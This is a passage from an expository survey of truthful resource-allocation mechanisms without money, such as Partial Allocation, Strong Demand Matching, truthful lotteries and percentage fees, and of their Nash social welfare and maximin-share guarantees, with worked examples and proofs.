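A mechanism that computes this allocation from reported values is not truthful. Suppose Alice values two divisible goods at 3 and 1, while Bob values each at 1. If both report honestly, Alice gets the first good and Bob the second, which is worth 1 to him. Now suppose Bob reports 2 and 1. If Alice gets a fraction x of the first good and Bob gets everything else, the product of their reported values is 3x × (3 − 2x), which is highest at x = 3/4. Bob then gets a quarter of the first good and all of the second, worth 1.25 to him. He can get close to 1.33 by reporting a value just under 3 for the first good. If he reported more than 3, he would appear to prefer the first good to the second more strongly than Alice does, and he would receive two thirds of the first good and none of the second.

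*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two players who both prefer the first of two resources. One of them can gain up to 17 per cent by understating what the second resource is worth to her relative to the first. *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) uses the same example and describes this as potentially "a huge incentive in practical applications".

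### The Partial Allocation mechanism

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel remove the incentive by reducing each player's share according to how much her presence costs the others. Write P₋ᵢ(x) for the product of the reported values of all players except i in the allocation x. Their Partial Allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Compute a proportionally fair allocation x* from the reports.
2. For each player i, compute the allocation y that would be proportionally fair for the others if she were absent.
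3. Give player i a fraction fᵢ of everything she holds in x*, and discard the rest, where

fᵢ = P₋ᵢ(x*) / P₋ᵢ(y).

In the example, Alice's presence halves Bob's value, from 2 to 1, so she keeps half of the first good. Bob's presence lowers Alice's value from 4 to 3, so he keeps three quarters of the second good. Bob no longer gains by lying, because his lie would lower Alice's value further, so he would keep less.

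| | Bob reports 1 and 1 | Bob reports 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's true value before discarding | 1 | 1.25 |
| Alice's value before discarding | 3 | 2.25 |
| Alice's value if Bob were absent | 4 | 4 |
| Fraction Bob keeps | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Bob's final value | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The result is always feasible. If player i were absent, the others could still have what x* gives them, so the best product they could reach is at least P₋ᵢ(x*). This means fᵢ is at most 1, so no player receives more than x* gives her, and x* fits within the supply.

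For truthfulness, suppose that player i's report leads the mechanism to choose the allocation x before discarding. Her final value is

vᵢ(fᵢ · x) = fᵢ · vᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) × P₋ᵢ(x) / P₋ᵢ(y).

Her report does not affect the denominator, since the others' best allocation without her depends only on their own reports. The numerator is the product of everyone's values, calculated from her true valuation and the others' reported ones. If she reports honestly, the mechanism maximises this product, so she cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report.

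The first equality in the formula requires valuations that are homogeneous of degree one, meaning that a fraction f of any bundle is worth f times as much as the whole bundle. Additive valuations have this property, as do Leontief valuations, under which a player needs goods in fixed proportions, such as processor time and memory. The mechanism can also handle diminishing returns if the organiser knows how value scales with quantity. If a player's value grows with the square root of the quantity, she must keep a fraction fᵢ² of her share to reduce her value to a fraction fᵢ of what the full share is worth.

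The discarded goods do the work of a payment. Given the others' reports, each player can bring about various bundles, and each bundle comes with a fraction that she would lose. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden call this approach "money burning", because the organiser lowers the quality of the service and nobody collects what the player gives up. A loss of a quarter means the same to Bob whether he states his values as 1 and 1 or as 1,000 and 1,000, so the organiser doesn't need to know the scale of anyone's values, as Cole and colleagues point out. (In logarithms, the reduction is exactly a VCG payment.)

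### The guarantee of 1/e

The fraction a player keeps could in principle be tiny, since it divides one product by another, and each may have many factors. Proportional fairness rules this out. Suppose player i leaves and the others move from x* to their best allocation y. Let d_k be the proportional change in player k's value. Player i's own change is −1, because she now has nothing. The inequality that defines proportional fairness therefore becomes

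Σ d_k − 1 ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the n − 1 remaining players. Their proportional gains add up to at most 1, and the fraction that player i keeps is one divided by the product of the terms 1 + d_k. For a given sum, this product is largest when all the gains are equal, so

fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(−(n−1)).

The bound is 1/2 for two players and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. Every player therefore gets more than 36 per cent of her proportionally fair value, so NSW is also more than 36 per cent of its maximum. This matches the approximation ratio of e ≈ 2.718 that Brânzei and colleagues attribute to the mechanism.

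The bound is tight for this mechanism. When n players share a single good, each has a proportionally fair share of 1/n. If one of them left, each of the others would have 1/(n − 1), so the product of their values would rise by the factor in the bound. With two players, each keeps only a quarter of the good, so the mechanism discards half of it. All players keep the same fraction of their shares in this case, so the ratio for NSW is just as bad.

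Cole and colleagues also allow for players with unequal weights, such as departments with different priorities. A player with twice the weight of her only rival keeps at least 58 per cent of her share, and the rival keeps at least 44 per cent. They state the guarantee for all valuations that are homogeneous of degree one, but the proof also needs concavity, which means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the same mixture of their values. Suppose three players share two identical servers and each can use only one, so her value is the larger of the two fractions she holds. The product of their values is highest when one player has a server to herself and the other two split the second. Without her, the other two would have a server each, so she keeps only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of her share, less than the guaranteed 1/e. The guarantee does hold for additive and Leontief valuations, which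 are both concave.

For these two kinds of valuation, the mechanism also leaves nobody envious, even though different players lose different fractions. The proof for Leontief valuations is short. We scale everyone's values so that proportionally fair shares are worth 1, and write w for the value of Bob's share to Alice. If Alice were absent, Bob would hold some multiple c of his share, since he always wants goods in the same proportions. If we then give that bundle to Alice and remove Bob instead, the bundle is worth c·w to her, whereas it was worth c to him, so the product of the values of the players present changes by a factor of w. The best product without Bob is therefore at least w times the best product without Alice. With this scaling, the fraction a player keeps is one divided by the best product without her. Alice's fraction is thus at least w times Bob's, so she values what she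 keeps at least as much as what he keeps. The proof for additive valuations compares the same two products, but has to reassign goods along chains of players.

### A ceiling on what truthful mechanisms can guarantee each player

A different truthful mechanism might guarantee more than 1/e. Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee every one of n players more than a fraction (n + 1)/(2n) of her proportionally fair value, even if all valuations are additive.

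Alice and Bob are dividing N small goods, each worth 1 to both of them, and two other goods, a and b. Good a is worth N + 1 to Alice and 1 to Bob, while b is worth N + 1 to Bob and 1 to Alice. The proportionally fair allocation gives each player the good they value most and half of the small goods, for a total value of 1.5N + 1 each. But if Alice claims that all goods are worth 1 to her, Bob appears to be the only one with a favourite. The proportionally fair allocation then gives him only b and gives Alice everything else, which has a true value to her of 2N + 1.

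Now consider any truthful mechanism that guarantees each player a fraction α. We can assume that it treats interchangeable goods alike. If it doesn't, run it on every possible relabelling of the goods and average the results. With additive valuations, averaging preserves both truthfulness and the guarantee. (Cole and colleagues instead renumber the goods, but a single numbering then has to suit every player at once.)

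When Alice makes her false claim, the mechanism must give her a reported value of at least α(N + 1). The good b contributes at most 1. The other N + 1 goods are identical in the reports, so she must get a fraction of at least α − 1/(N + 1) of each, including a. For large N, her true value is then about 2αN. Reporting honestly must give her at least as much, and the same argument applies to Bob. But they cannot both get more than 1.5N + 1, because the proportionally fair allocation is Pareto optimal. So as N grows, α cannot stay above 3/4.

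Each of the n players has a special good that she values about as much as the whole pile. If she is honest, her proportionally fair value is 1 + 1/n times the value of the pile. The lie would secure her a fraction α of twice the pile's value, so α can be at most (n + 1)/(2n).

| Players | Partial Allocation guarantees | No truthful mechanism can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
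| 3 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.550 |
| limit | 0.368 | 0.500 |

The ceiling depends on having many goods. For two goods, *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) presents mechanisms that guarantee 0.828 for two players and 0.775 for three. In the two-player version, each player's values are scaled so that the second good is worth 1. Suppose Bob values the first good at v and Alice values it more. If v is at most 1 and Alice's value is above 1, each player gets their favourite. If v is above 1, Bob gets a fraction 1/v of the second good and 1/2 − 1/(2v²) of the first, and Alice gets the rest of the first. In the running example, Bob's honest report is v = 1, so he gets the whole second good and neither player loses anything. Reporting v = 2 would get him half of the second good and three eighths of the first, worth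 0.875 to him instead of 1. The worst case for the guarantee is v = 1 + √2.

### From individual guarantees to Nash social welfare

A guarantee for every player is stronger than a guarantee for NSW. Suppose a mechanism gives one of ten players a quarter of her proportionally fair value and the others 90 per cent of theirs. The individual guarantee is then 25 per cent, but NSW is 79 per cent of its maximum. Cole and colleagues therefore note that their ceiling does not apply to NSW, and they leave open whether a truthful mechanism could guarantee much more than 1/e of the maximum NSW.

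For two players with additive valuations, combining this discarding with an equal split does better. Suppose each player's values are scaled so that all the goods together are worth 1, and let a and b be the values Alice and Bob get from their shares in the proportionally fair allocation. If Alice were absent, Bob would get everything, worth 1 to him instead of b, so Alice keeps a fraction b of her share. Bob likewise keeps a fraction a of his, so both end up with a value of a × b. An equal split would give each of them 1/2, so they always agree on which of the two outcomes is better.

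The organiser can run Partial Allocation when a × b exceeds 1/2 and split everything equally otherwise. A player who lies gets either 1/2 or a Partial Allocation outcome no better than the honest one, so honesty remains optimal. The maximum NSW is √(ab), so the approximation ratio is √(ab) divided by the larger of ab and 1/2. This is at most √2 ≈ 1.41, compared with 2 for either procedure alone. In the running example, the organiser splits everything equally, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 1, while Partial Allocation would give them 1.5 and 0.75.

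A change to the ceiling proof gives a lower bound on the unavoidable loss of NSW. Suppose each special good is worth two piles to the player who wants it. If Alice again claims that all goods are alike, the highest product is 2, reached by giving her the whole pile and Bob only b, for reported values of 1 and 2 piles. If the mechanism instead gives her a fraction y of the pile, and hence of a, the product is at most y(3 − y), and the lie is truly worth 3y piles to her. A truthful mechanism must give each honest player at least 3y piles, but the goods are worth only five piles in total, even if each goes to the player who values it most. So y is at most 5/6, and the product is at most 65/36 instead of 2. No truthful mechanism without payments can therefore guarantee two players more than √(65/72), or about 95 per cent, of the maximum NSW. For two players, the best possible ratio of maximum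 to guaranteed NSW is between 1.05 and 1.41.

### Strong Demand Matching

Guarantees close to 1 are possible when every good attracts many players. Cole and colleagues propose their Strong Demand Matching mechanism for situations like the privatisation of state-owned firms in Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, though the actual auction did not use it. The privatisation was meant to distribute shares fairly and discover their market prices. For 1,000 crowns, about $35 or a fifth of the average monthly salary, a citizen could buy 1,000 vouchers and bid them for shares in 1,491 firms. More than 90 per cent of those eligible took part.

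The mechanism gives each player one unit of token money and lets her spend it on only one good. All prices start at 1. At price p, a good has room for p players, rounded down, and each of them gets a fraction 1/p of it. Each player wants the good that offers her the most value per token. If the mechanism can't place everyone on a good they want, it raises the prices of the over-demanded goods by a common factor. It pauses when one of these prices reaches a whole number, which makes room for another player, or when a player becomes equally interested in a good outside the over-demanded group. It then tries again to place everyone.

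In the running example, Alice wants the first good at the starting prices and Bob is indifferent, so he takes the second. Each gets a whole good, and the mechanism discards nothing. If Bob instead reports values of 2 and 1, both players want the first good, and its price rises to 2. He then gets either half of the first good or all of the second, and neither is worth more to him than the 1 he gets by reporting truthfully.

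In general, lying fails because the mechanism stops at the lowest prices at which it can place everyone. Suppose a player's lie places her on a good she truly wants most at the resulting prices. The same placement would have worked at those prices with her honest report, so the honest prices are no higher. If the lie places her on a good she doesn't want most, the mechanism could continue from the resulting prices with her true valuation, and it would find her a place she likes at least as much before the price of that good rose.

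The guarantee depends on the prices p*ⱼ that would prevail in a market where each player has one token and may buy several goods. Such a market produces the proportionally fair allocation. Strong Demand Matching gives every player at least a fraction

minⱼ p*ⱼ / ⌈p*ⱼ⌉

of her proportionally fair value, where ⌈p⌉ is p rounded up to a whole number. To derive this, link each player to the goods she buys in the market. Trades among indifferent players can remove any cycles, which leaves a collection of trees. Put a player at the root of each tree, and place every player on a good directly below her if there is one, and otherwise on the good above her. All the players placed on good j then spend their whole token on it in the market, except possibly the one just above it. At most ⌈p*ⱼ⌉ players can therefore end up there. Multiplying all the market prices by the largest value of ⌈p*ⱼ⌉/p*ⱼ makes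 room for them without changing which goods anyone prefers. The mechanism's own prices are no higher than these, so no player loses by more than that factor.

If every market price is at least k, for a whole number k, the guarantee is at least k/(k + 1). With k = 10, it is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the lowest price is 0.2, the guarantee is only 20 per cent, which is worse than Partial Allocation's. Millions of citizens bidding for fewer than 1,500 firms would make the average price very high, but the guarantee depends on the price of the least popular firm. In the examples that establish the (n + 1)/(2n) ceiling, there are far more goods than players, so most prices are close to zero.

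### The cost of discarding goods

Partial Allocation discards nothing if the players want different goods, but if many players want the same single good, it discards almost 63 per cent of it. The organiser can't return the surplus to the players, because losing it deters them from lying. Brânzei and colleagues conclude that the mechanism can't be used in many real settings because it leaves goods unallocated. They instead study the Trading Post mechanism, which allocates everything but is not truthful.

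Discarding goods can nevertheless raise the total value that a truthful mechanism guarantees. *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (Cheung, 2016) considers two players and two goods, with each player's values scaled to add up to 1. Cheung's computer calculations show that, to within one part in a billion, no truthful mechanism that hands out everything can guarantee more than 5/6 of the maximum sum of values. He then constructs a mechanism that withholds some of the goods and guarantees more than 5/6. For two players and any number of goods, he averages several variants of Partial Allocation to guarantee 0.678 of the maximum sum, slightly above the earlier record of 2/3. Neither result improves the individual guarantee of 1/e, and in 2025 Zeng and colleagues still described Partial Allocation as the state of the art among exactly truthful mechanisms without payments.

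A truthful rule can respond to reports and still hand out everything. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) let each player nominate her n − 1 favourite goods. She starts with 1/n of every good, gains another 1/n of each good she nominates, and loses 1/(n(n − 1)) of a good for every other player who nominates it. The gains and losses cancel, so the fractions of each good add up to 1. Her report affects her own share only through these gains, so she does best by nominating the goods she values most. The rule is also envy-free.

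But the nomination rule can fall far short of proportional fairness. Suppose each of n players values a separate set of k goods at 1 per good and all other goods at 0. Proportional fairness gives each player her whole set, worth k. The nomination rule gives her goods worth only (k + n − 1)/n to her, which is close to what she would get from an equal split when k is large. Ma and colleagues designed the rule for a different fairness standard, as a step towards lotteries over indivisible goods.

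Leaving goods unused is hardest to defend when each player needs exactly one, as with housing. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) shows how to penalise players without leaving anyone homeless. Its mechanism picks a random half of the players and guarantees each at least the value of a randomly chosen house. It then improves on that baseline by applying Partial Allocation to their probabilities of getting each house. Whatever these players don't receive goes to the other half, and the procedure repeats. The second group's reports don't affect the first group's allocation, and the first group never gets back what it gave up, so the penalties still deter misreporting even though every house is occupied.

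This comes with a weaker guarantee. Abebe and colleagues compare each player's value with their value in the Nash bargaining solution where disagreement means a random house. The worst-case ratio grows with the number of players, n, but more slowly than any power of n. They prove that for every mechanism, truthful or not, that uses only the players' rankings of the houses, the ratio grows in proportion to n. Their bound isn't constant because removing players from a matching market can make some of those who remain worse off, which does not happen with additive valuations and no limit on how much a player may hold.

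Zeng and colleagues give up exact truthfulness instead. They train a neural network on past or simulated requests to adjust the proportionally fair allocation. The training maximises the average logarithm of NSW while keeping the average gain from lying below a chosen limit. The network can still withhold goods, but it does not have to withhold enough to deter every lie. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) keeps the exact maximisation of NSW and bounds how much a player can gain by lying.

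## Lotteries over indivisible goods

An organiser who can't cut a painting in half can give each of two players a 50 per cent chance of getting it. The truthful mechanisms for divisible goods also work for indivisible ones if each player's share of a good becomes their chance of receiving it. The guarantees then apply to each player's expected value before the draw, and somebody may end up with nothing afterwards.

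### Two kinds of truthful lottery

A lottery is universally truthful if it picks one of several deterministic truthful mechanisms at random, independently of the reports. Honesty is then optimal even for a player who knows in advance which mechanism will be picked. A lottery is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises each player's expected value, whatever the others report. This weaker requirement assumes that players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected value. A player who prefers one good for certain to a 60 per cent chance of two might still gain by lying.

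The two-player mechanism in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* shows what the weaker requirement makes possible. Suppose Alice and Bob divide ten goods of nearly equal value and agree on which is best. They could toss a coin, let the winner pick one good and give the loser the other nine. This is universally truthful but very uneven. Each player has an even chance of getting each good, and the organiser can keep those chances by randomly assigning each player one of two groups of five goods. If Alice and Bob had different favourites, the first procedure would give each of them their favourite for certain and an even chance of every other good. The organiser can again keep these chances while dividing the other goods evenly.

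Every report leads to the same chances as before, so nobody can raise their expected value by lying. But the new lottery is no longer universally truthful, because for some valuations a player who knew how the coin would land could gain by misreporting to change the split.

### Fractions as probabilities

With additive valuations, any mechanism for divisible goods doubles as a lottery over indivisible ones, as Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017), in *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, point out. The derivation is short. Suppose the divisible mechanism gives player i a fraction xᵢ(g) of each good g. The lottery instead gives her the whole of g with probability xᵢ(g), and if the mechanism discards part of g, nobody gets g with the remaining probability. Her expected value is

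Σ xᵢ(g) · vᵢ(g),

summed over the goods, which is exactly her value for the fractions. A false report therefore changes her expected value in the lottery by as much as it would change her value in the divisible mechanism. If one is truthful, the other is truthful in expectation.

This argument depends only on each person's probability of receiving each good, so the organiser may link the draws for different goods in any way. If values were not additive, the links would matter. For example, someone might value half of each of two shoes at half the value of the pair, but separate coin tosses for the left and right shoes would give them the pair only a quarter of the time.

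Abebe and colleagues read the Partial Allocation mechanism in this way. Each player's expected value is then at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of her proportionally fair value. The maximum NSW is at least as high for divisible goods as for indivisible ones, since dividing goods only adds possible allocations. The NSW of the players' expected values is therefore at least 1/e of the maximum for the indivisible goods. No deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of that maximum, with or without fixed payments.

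### Before and after the draw

The NSW of expected values is the most lenient way to judge a lottery. Expected NSW, which is the average NSW of the allocations the lottery might draw, weighted by their probabilities, is stricter. It never exceeds the NSW of expected values and can be far lower. The strictest measure is the NSW of the worst allocation the lottery might draw.

Dobzinski and colleagues give an example with n players and n goods, in which each player values a different good at 1 and the others at 0. If each good goes to a player chosen independently at random, each player has an expected value of 1/n, so the NSW of expected values is 1/n. But the NSW of the drawn allocation is positive only if every good reaches the player who values it, which happens with probability 1/nⁿ, or one in ten billion for ten players. Giving each of the ten players exactly one good at random raises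 the probability to about one in 3.6 million.

Partial Allocation responds to the reports, and here it gives every player her good for certain. It does worse when players compete. If ten players each value each of ten goods at 1, every player's expected value is (9/10)⁹ ≈ 0.39. The organiser could match players and goods at random and let each player keep her good with probability 0.39. All ten players keep their goods with a probability of about one in 13,000 if he draws separately for each player, but 39 per cent if a single draw decides whether all or none of them do. Each player's expected value is the same either way.

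For two players, a lottery that ignores the reports does reasonably well even by expected NSW. The organiser tosses a fair coin for each good, so each player gets, on average, half the value of her bundle in the best allocation. NSW uses the square root of each player's value, and the square root of a fraction is at least as large as the fraction, so the average root is also at least half of what it would be in the best allocation. The two bundles contain different goods, so the draws for them are independent and the averages multiply, which makes expected NSW at least a quarter of the maximum. For n players, the same derivation gives a guarantee of only 1/nⁿ of the maximum, and the example with different favourites attains this bound.

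### Maximin share in every draw

Recent research on truthful lotteries has concentrated on guarantees that hold in every draw, usually measured against the maximin share. With n players, a player's maximin share is the most value she can guarantee herself by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the one she values least. If Carol values a desk at 4, a lamp at 3 and a rug at 1 and shares them with one other player, her maximin share is 4, because she can put the desk in one bundle and the lamp and rug in the other.

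Amanatidis and colleagues showed that 1/⌊m/2⌋ is the largest fraction of this share that deterministic truthful mechanisms without money can guarantee two players when all m goods must be handed out. Here ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down, so the fraction is a fifth for ten goods. In their proof, a player controls a set of goods if some report secures her the whole set whatever the other player reports. Truthfulness implies that each good is controlled by at least one player. If Alice controlled two goods together, she would get both whenever she valued them far above the rest, even if they made up nearly all of Bob's value and he would have been content with one. A mechanism with any useful guarantee must therefore prevent either player from controlling two goods together. With three or more goods, such a mechanism can do little more than let a player pick a single good from a list. Each draw of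 a universally truthful lottery is the outcome of a deterministic truthful mechanism, so the same limit applies to every draw.

Lotteries that are truthful only in expectation can do much better. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) gives a lottery that guarantees each of the n players at least 1/n of her maximin share, however many goods there are. Each player gets each good with probability 1/n, so reports cannot affect anyone's expected value. They affect only how the draws for different goods are correlated. Standard rounding methods can correlate the draws so that each player always gets exactly one of her n favourite goods, one of her next n, and so on.

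A short calculation proves the guarantee. The good that a player gets from each group of n is worth at least as much as the last good in that group and each of the n − 1 goods that follow it in her ranking. Her bundle is therefore worth at least 1/n of all the goods left after removing her top n − 1. In any division into n bundles, at least one bundle contains none of those top goods, so her maximin share is at most the value of the goods left.

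Giving every player an equal chance of each good can't guarantee more than 1/n, however the organiser links the draws. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag therefore use chances that depend on the players' rankings of the goods. They place the players in a circle and consider n picking orders, each starting with a different player. Each player takes one good in turn, and the last also gets everything left over. Choosing one of these orders at random would be universally truthful, but the allocation would be very uneven. They therefore keep each player's chance of getting each good under that random choice, but spread the leftovers more evenly.

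When it is a player's turn and k players, including her, have yet to pick, the remaining goods are worth at least k times her maximin share to her, because each good already taken belongs to only one bundle of her best division. She takes the good she values most, so a fraction 1/k of the goods left after everyone has picked would bring her up to her maximin share. But these fractions add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which exceeds 1, so the players have to accept less. After some further losses, each player is guaranteed 1/(H + 2) of her maximin share, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), and this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. No procedure that uses only rankings can do much better, even if the players are honest.

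Ma and colleagues then found a truthful lottery that guarantees each player one sixth of her maximin share, for any number of players. It starts from their nomination rule, under which a player improves her chance of getting a good by naming it among her n − 1 favourites. Ordinary rounding could leave her short by the value of one good, which may be her entire maximin share. The lottery therefore first assigns valuable goods by a random matching. A good worth at least a sixth of a player's share is enough to meet her guarantee, and a player who misses out receives several less valuable goods instead. The reported values determine which goods count as valuable, but they affect only how the draws are linked. The probabilities still depend only on the nominations, so a player gains nothing by exaggerating her values.

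The constant guarantee matters mainly for large groups. With ten players, the earlier rule guarantees 21 per cent of the maximin share and the newer rule guarantees 17 per cent. The newer rule does better only with 32 or more players.

### Limits on truthful lotteries

For two players, the mechanism of Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag guarantees 2/3 of the maximin share in every draw. Babaioff and Frosh (2026) prove in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* that no truthful lottery without payments can guarantee more. Their example has four goods, say a painting, a piano and two chairs, and three possible valuations, scaled so that every maximin share is 3.

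| Player | Painting | Piano | First chair | Second chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the piano | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers the painting | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Torn | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a truthful lottery guarantees more than 70 per cent of the maximin share, so that every draw gives each player a value above 2.1. If Alice prefers the piano and Bob the painting, both must get their favourite in every draw, and only the chairs are left to chance. If Alice instead claims to be torn, Bob must still get the painting, and Alice must get the piano and at least one chair. Telling the truth must be at least as good for her, so an honest Alice gets at least one chair on average. The same is true of Bob. Since there are only two chairs, each of them gets exactly one on average. If Alice really is torn and Bob still prefers the painting, she must also get the piano and exactly one chair on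 average, for a value of 3, because if she got more, an Alice who prefers the piano would claim to be torn.

Now suppose both players report that they prefer the painting. Every draw must give one of them the painting and the other everything else. At least one player, say Alice, gets the larger bundle at least half the time. If she is actually torn, the two bundles are worth 2.1 and 4 to her, so this false report earns her at least 3.05 on average. An honest report would earn her 3, so the lottery is not truthful. Replacing 2.1 with numbers closer to 2 brings the limit down to 2/3.

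Babaioff and Frosh also prove upper limits of 6/7 for three players and 9/10 for more than three, even if the organiser may discard goods. Their example for the 9/10 limit has n + 5 goods for n players, few enough that honest players could always receive their full maximin shares.

| Players | Known truthful lotteries guarantee | No truthful lottery can guarantee more than | Known guarantee if all are honest |
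|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 32 or more | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78, approaching 1 for very large groups |

For three or more players, there is still a wide gap between what truthful lotteries are known to achieve and the proven limits.

### Nash social welfare in every draw

Guaranteeing each player's maximin share does little to ensure a high NSW. Suppose Alice wants only good a and Bob wants only good b. However the two goods are split into two bundles, each player values at least one bundle at zero, so both maximin shares are zero. Giving b to Alice and a to Bob therefore meets both shares, but its NSW is zero. Bu and Tao's two-player lottery is envy-free up to one good in every draw, but this allocation also has that property, because removing the only good in the other player's bundle leaves nothing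 to envy.

Even when all values are positive, an allocation can give every player her maximin share and still have far less than the maximum NSW. With two goods and two players, each player's maximin share is the value of the good she likes less, so any allocation that gives each player one good meets the guarantee. In the example behind the deterministic impossibility, one such allocation has about ten times the NSW of the other, and larger values make this factor arbitrarily large.

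No published result seems to address directly whether a truthful lottery can guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum NSW in every draw for general additive valuations, but the same example shows that it cannot. Alice values a and b at 1 and 100. Bob values them either at 100 and 1,000,000 or at 100,000,000 and 101,000,000. For each of Bob's valuations, only one allocation comes within a factor of 9.9 of the maximum NSW. A lottery that guarantees this ratio in every draw must therefore always give Bob b in the first case and a in the second, so its allocation is not random in either case. The proof against deterministic mechanisms then applies to it too, even if payments vary from draw to draw. The same argument with larger numbers rules out any other fixed ratio.

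Allowing rare failures changes the result for these two valuations. Suppose that when Bob reports the second valuation, the lottery gives him good a alone in 99 draws out of 100 and both goods in the other. If this is his true valuation, reporting it gives him an expected value of 101,010,000, slightly more than the 101,000,000 he would get from b by lying. If he has the first valuation, claiming the second would lower his expected value from 1,000,000 to about 10,100. Bob therefore does best by reporting honestly in both cases, without any payments, and the best allocation comes up at least 99 per cent of the time. This lottery covers only two of Bob's possible valuations, so it is not a complete mechanism, but it shows that high expected NSW is still possible in this example even though no guarantee can hold for every draw.

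Bu and Tao prove that when there are two players and each good can have three possible values, no truthful lottery can combine Pareto optimality with envy-freeness up to adding and removing any fixed number of goods. They also find a truthful lottery that achieves Pareto optimality and envy-freeness up to one good when only two values are possible. For values of 0 and 1, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2020) presents a lottery that maximises NSW in every draw and under which no group of players can raise their expected values by lying together.

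## Charging a percentage of value instead of a fixed sum

Dobzinski and colleagues keep the goods indivisible, the allocation deterministic and truth-telling a dominant strategy, and change only how the players pay. Each player pays a percentage of the value she actually obtains, much as a client might owe her lawyer a share of any compensation. They presented this percentage-fee model at a conference in July 2023 and published the journal version in July 2026. With such fees, a truthful mechanism can maximise NSW exactly for any number of players and any non-negative valuations.

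### Menus of percentages

If player i has the valuation vᵢ and reports vᵢ′, her profit is

(1 − pᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) × vᵢ(f(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)),

where the fee pᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1. Her report can affect both the outcome and the percentage, but the percentage applies to her true value. The organiser therefore has to observe what the chosen outcome is worth to her, though not what other outcomes would have been worth.

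As with fixed prices, the other players' reports determine a menu, now with a single fee for each outcome, and the player wants the outcome that leaves her the most after the fee. She prefers the bundle T to the bundle S if

v(T) / v(S) > (1 − p(S)) / (1 − p(T)).

When an agent is charged a percentage of her value, her choice between bundles S and T depends on the ratio of v(T) to v(S), rather than on their difference as it does with fixed prices. The allocation with the highest NSW also depends on ratios of values, so doubling all her values changes neither her choice nor that allocation.

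The model excludes a fee of 100 per cent. If every player paid her full value, all profits would be zero whatever anyone reported, so every allocation rule would trivially count as truthful.

### A truthful mechanism that maximises Nash social welfare

Write P₋ᵢ(o) for the product of the reported values of all players except i in the outcome o. The mechanism chooses an outcome o with the highest product of all the reported values. If that product is positive, player i's fee is

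pᵢ = 1 − P₋ᵢ(o) / maxₐ P₋ᵢ(a),

where the maximum is over all outcomes a. The fraction she keeps is thus the others' product in the chosen outcome, divided by the highest product they could have had if the organiser had ignored her. If no outcome has a positive product, the mechanism chooses an outcome that everyone values at zero, such as handing out nothing, and charges no fee.

With two players, the fee for a bundle is its VCG price expressed as a percentage of the other player's value for all the goods. Suppose again that Alice values two indivisible goods at 3 and 2, and Bob values them at 5 and 4. Bob's two menus are as follows.

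| Bundle | Bob's value | VCG price | Profit at that price | Percentage fee | Profit at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| first good | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| second good | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 2.4 |
| both goods | 9 | 5 | 4 | not available | – |

If Bob received both goods, the formula would set his fee at 100 per cent, but the mechanism never chooses that allocation when a better one exists, because it leaves Alice with nothing. Bob does best with the second good, which he also receives when NSW is at its maximum. Without payments, he could gain by reporting 5 and 1 to get the first good instead. With the percentage fee, that lie would leave him with 2 instead of 2.4.

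The general proof has to show that the fees are valid and that no one can gain by lying. If the highest product is positive, every factor in it is positive, so P₋ᵢ(o) is positive too. Since P₋ᵢ(o) is also no larger than its maximum, the fee is at least 0 and below 1.

For truthfulness, fix the other players' reports and let D be the maximum of P₋ᵢ. Player i's report does not affect D. Suppose first that the product of her true values and the others' reported values is positive for some outcome. If she is honest, the mechanism chooses an outcome o that maximises this product, and her profit is

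vᵢ(o) × P₋ᵢ(o) / D.

If a lie leads to some other outcome w with a positive reported product, her profit is vᵢ(w) × P₋ᵢ(w) / D. This cannot be larger than her profit from telling the truth, since o maximises the numerator. If the lie makes every product zero, she receives an outcome worth nothing to her, so her profit is zero.

In the remaining case, the product is zero for every outcome when she reports honestly, so her honest profit is zero. A lie can change the outcome only by making some product appear positive. In the outcome w that the mechanism then chooses, the others' product P₋ᵢ(w) is positive. But vᵢ(w) × P₋ᵢ(w) is zero by assumption, so vᵢ(w) must be zero and the lie earns her nothing.

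The theorem requires only that all values are positive, or that they are non-negative and some outcome is worth zero to every player. It assumes nothing about goods, so players may value bundles whose parts are useless on their own, or care about what other people receive.

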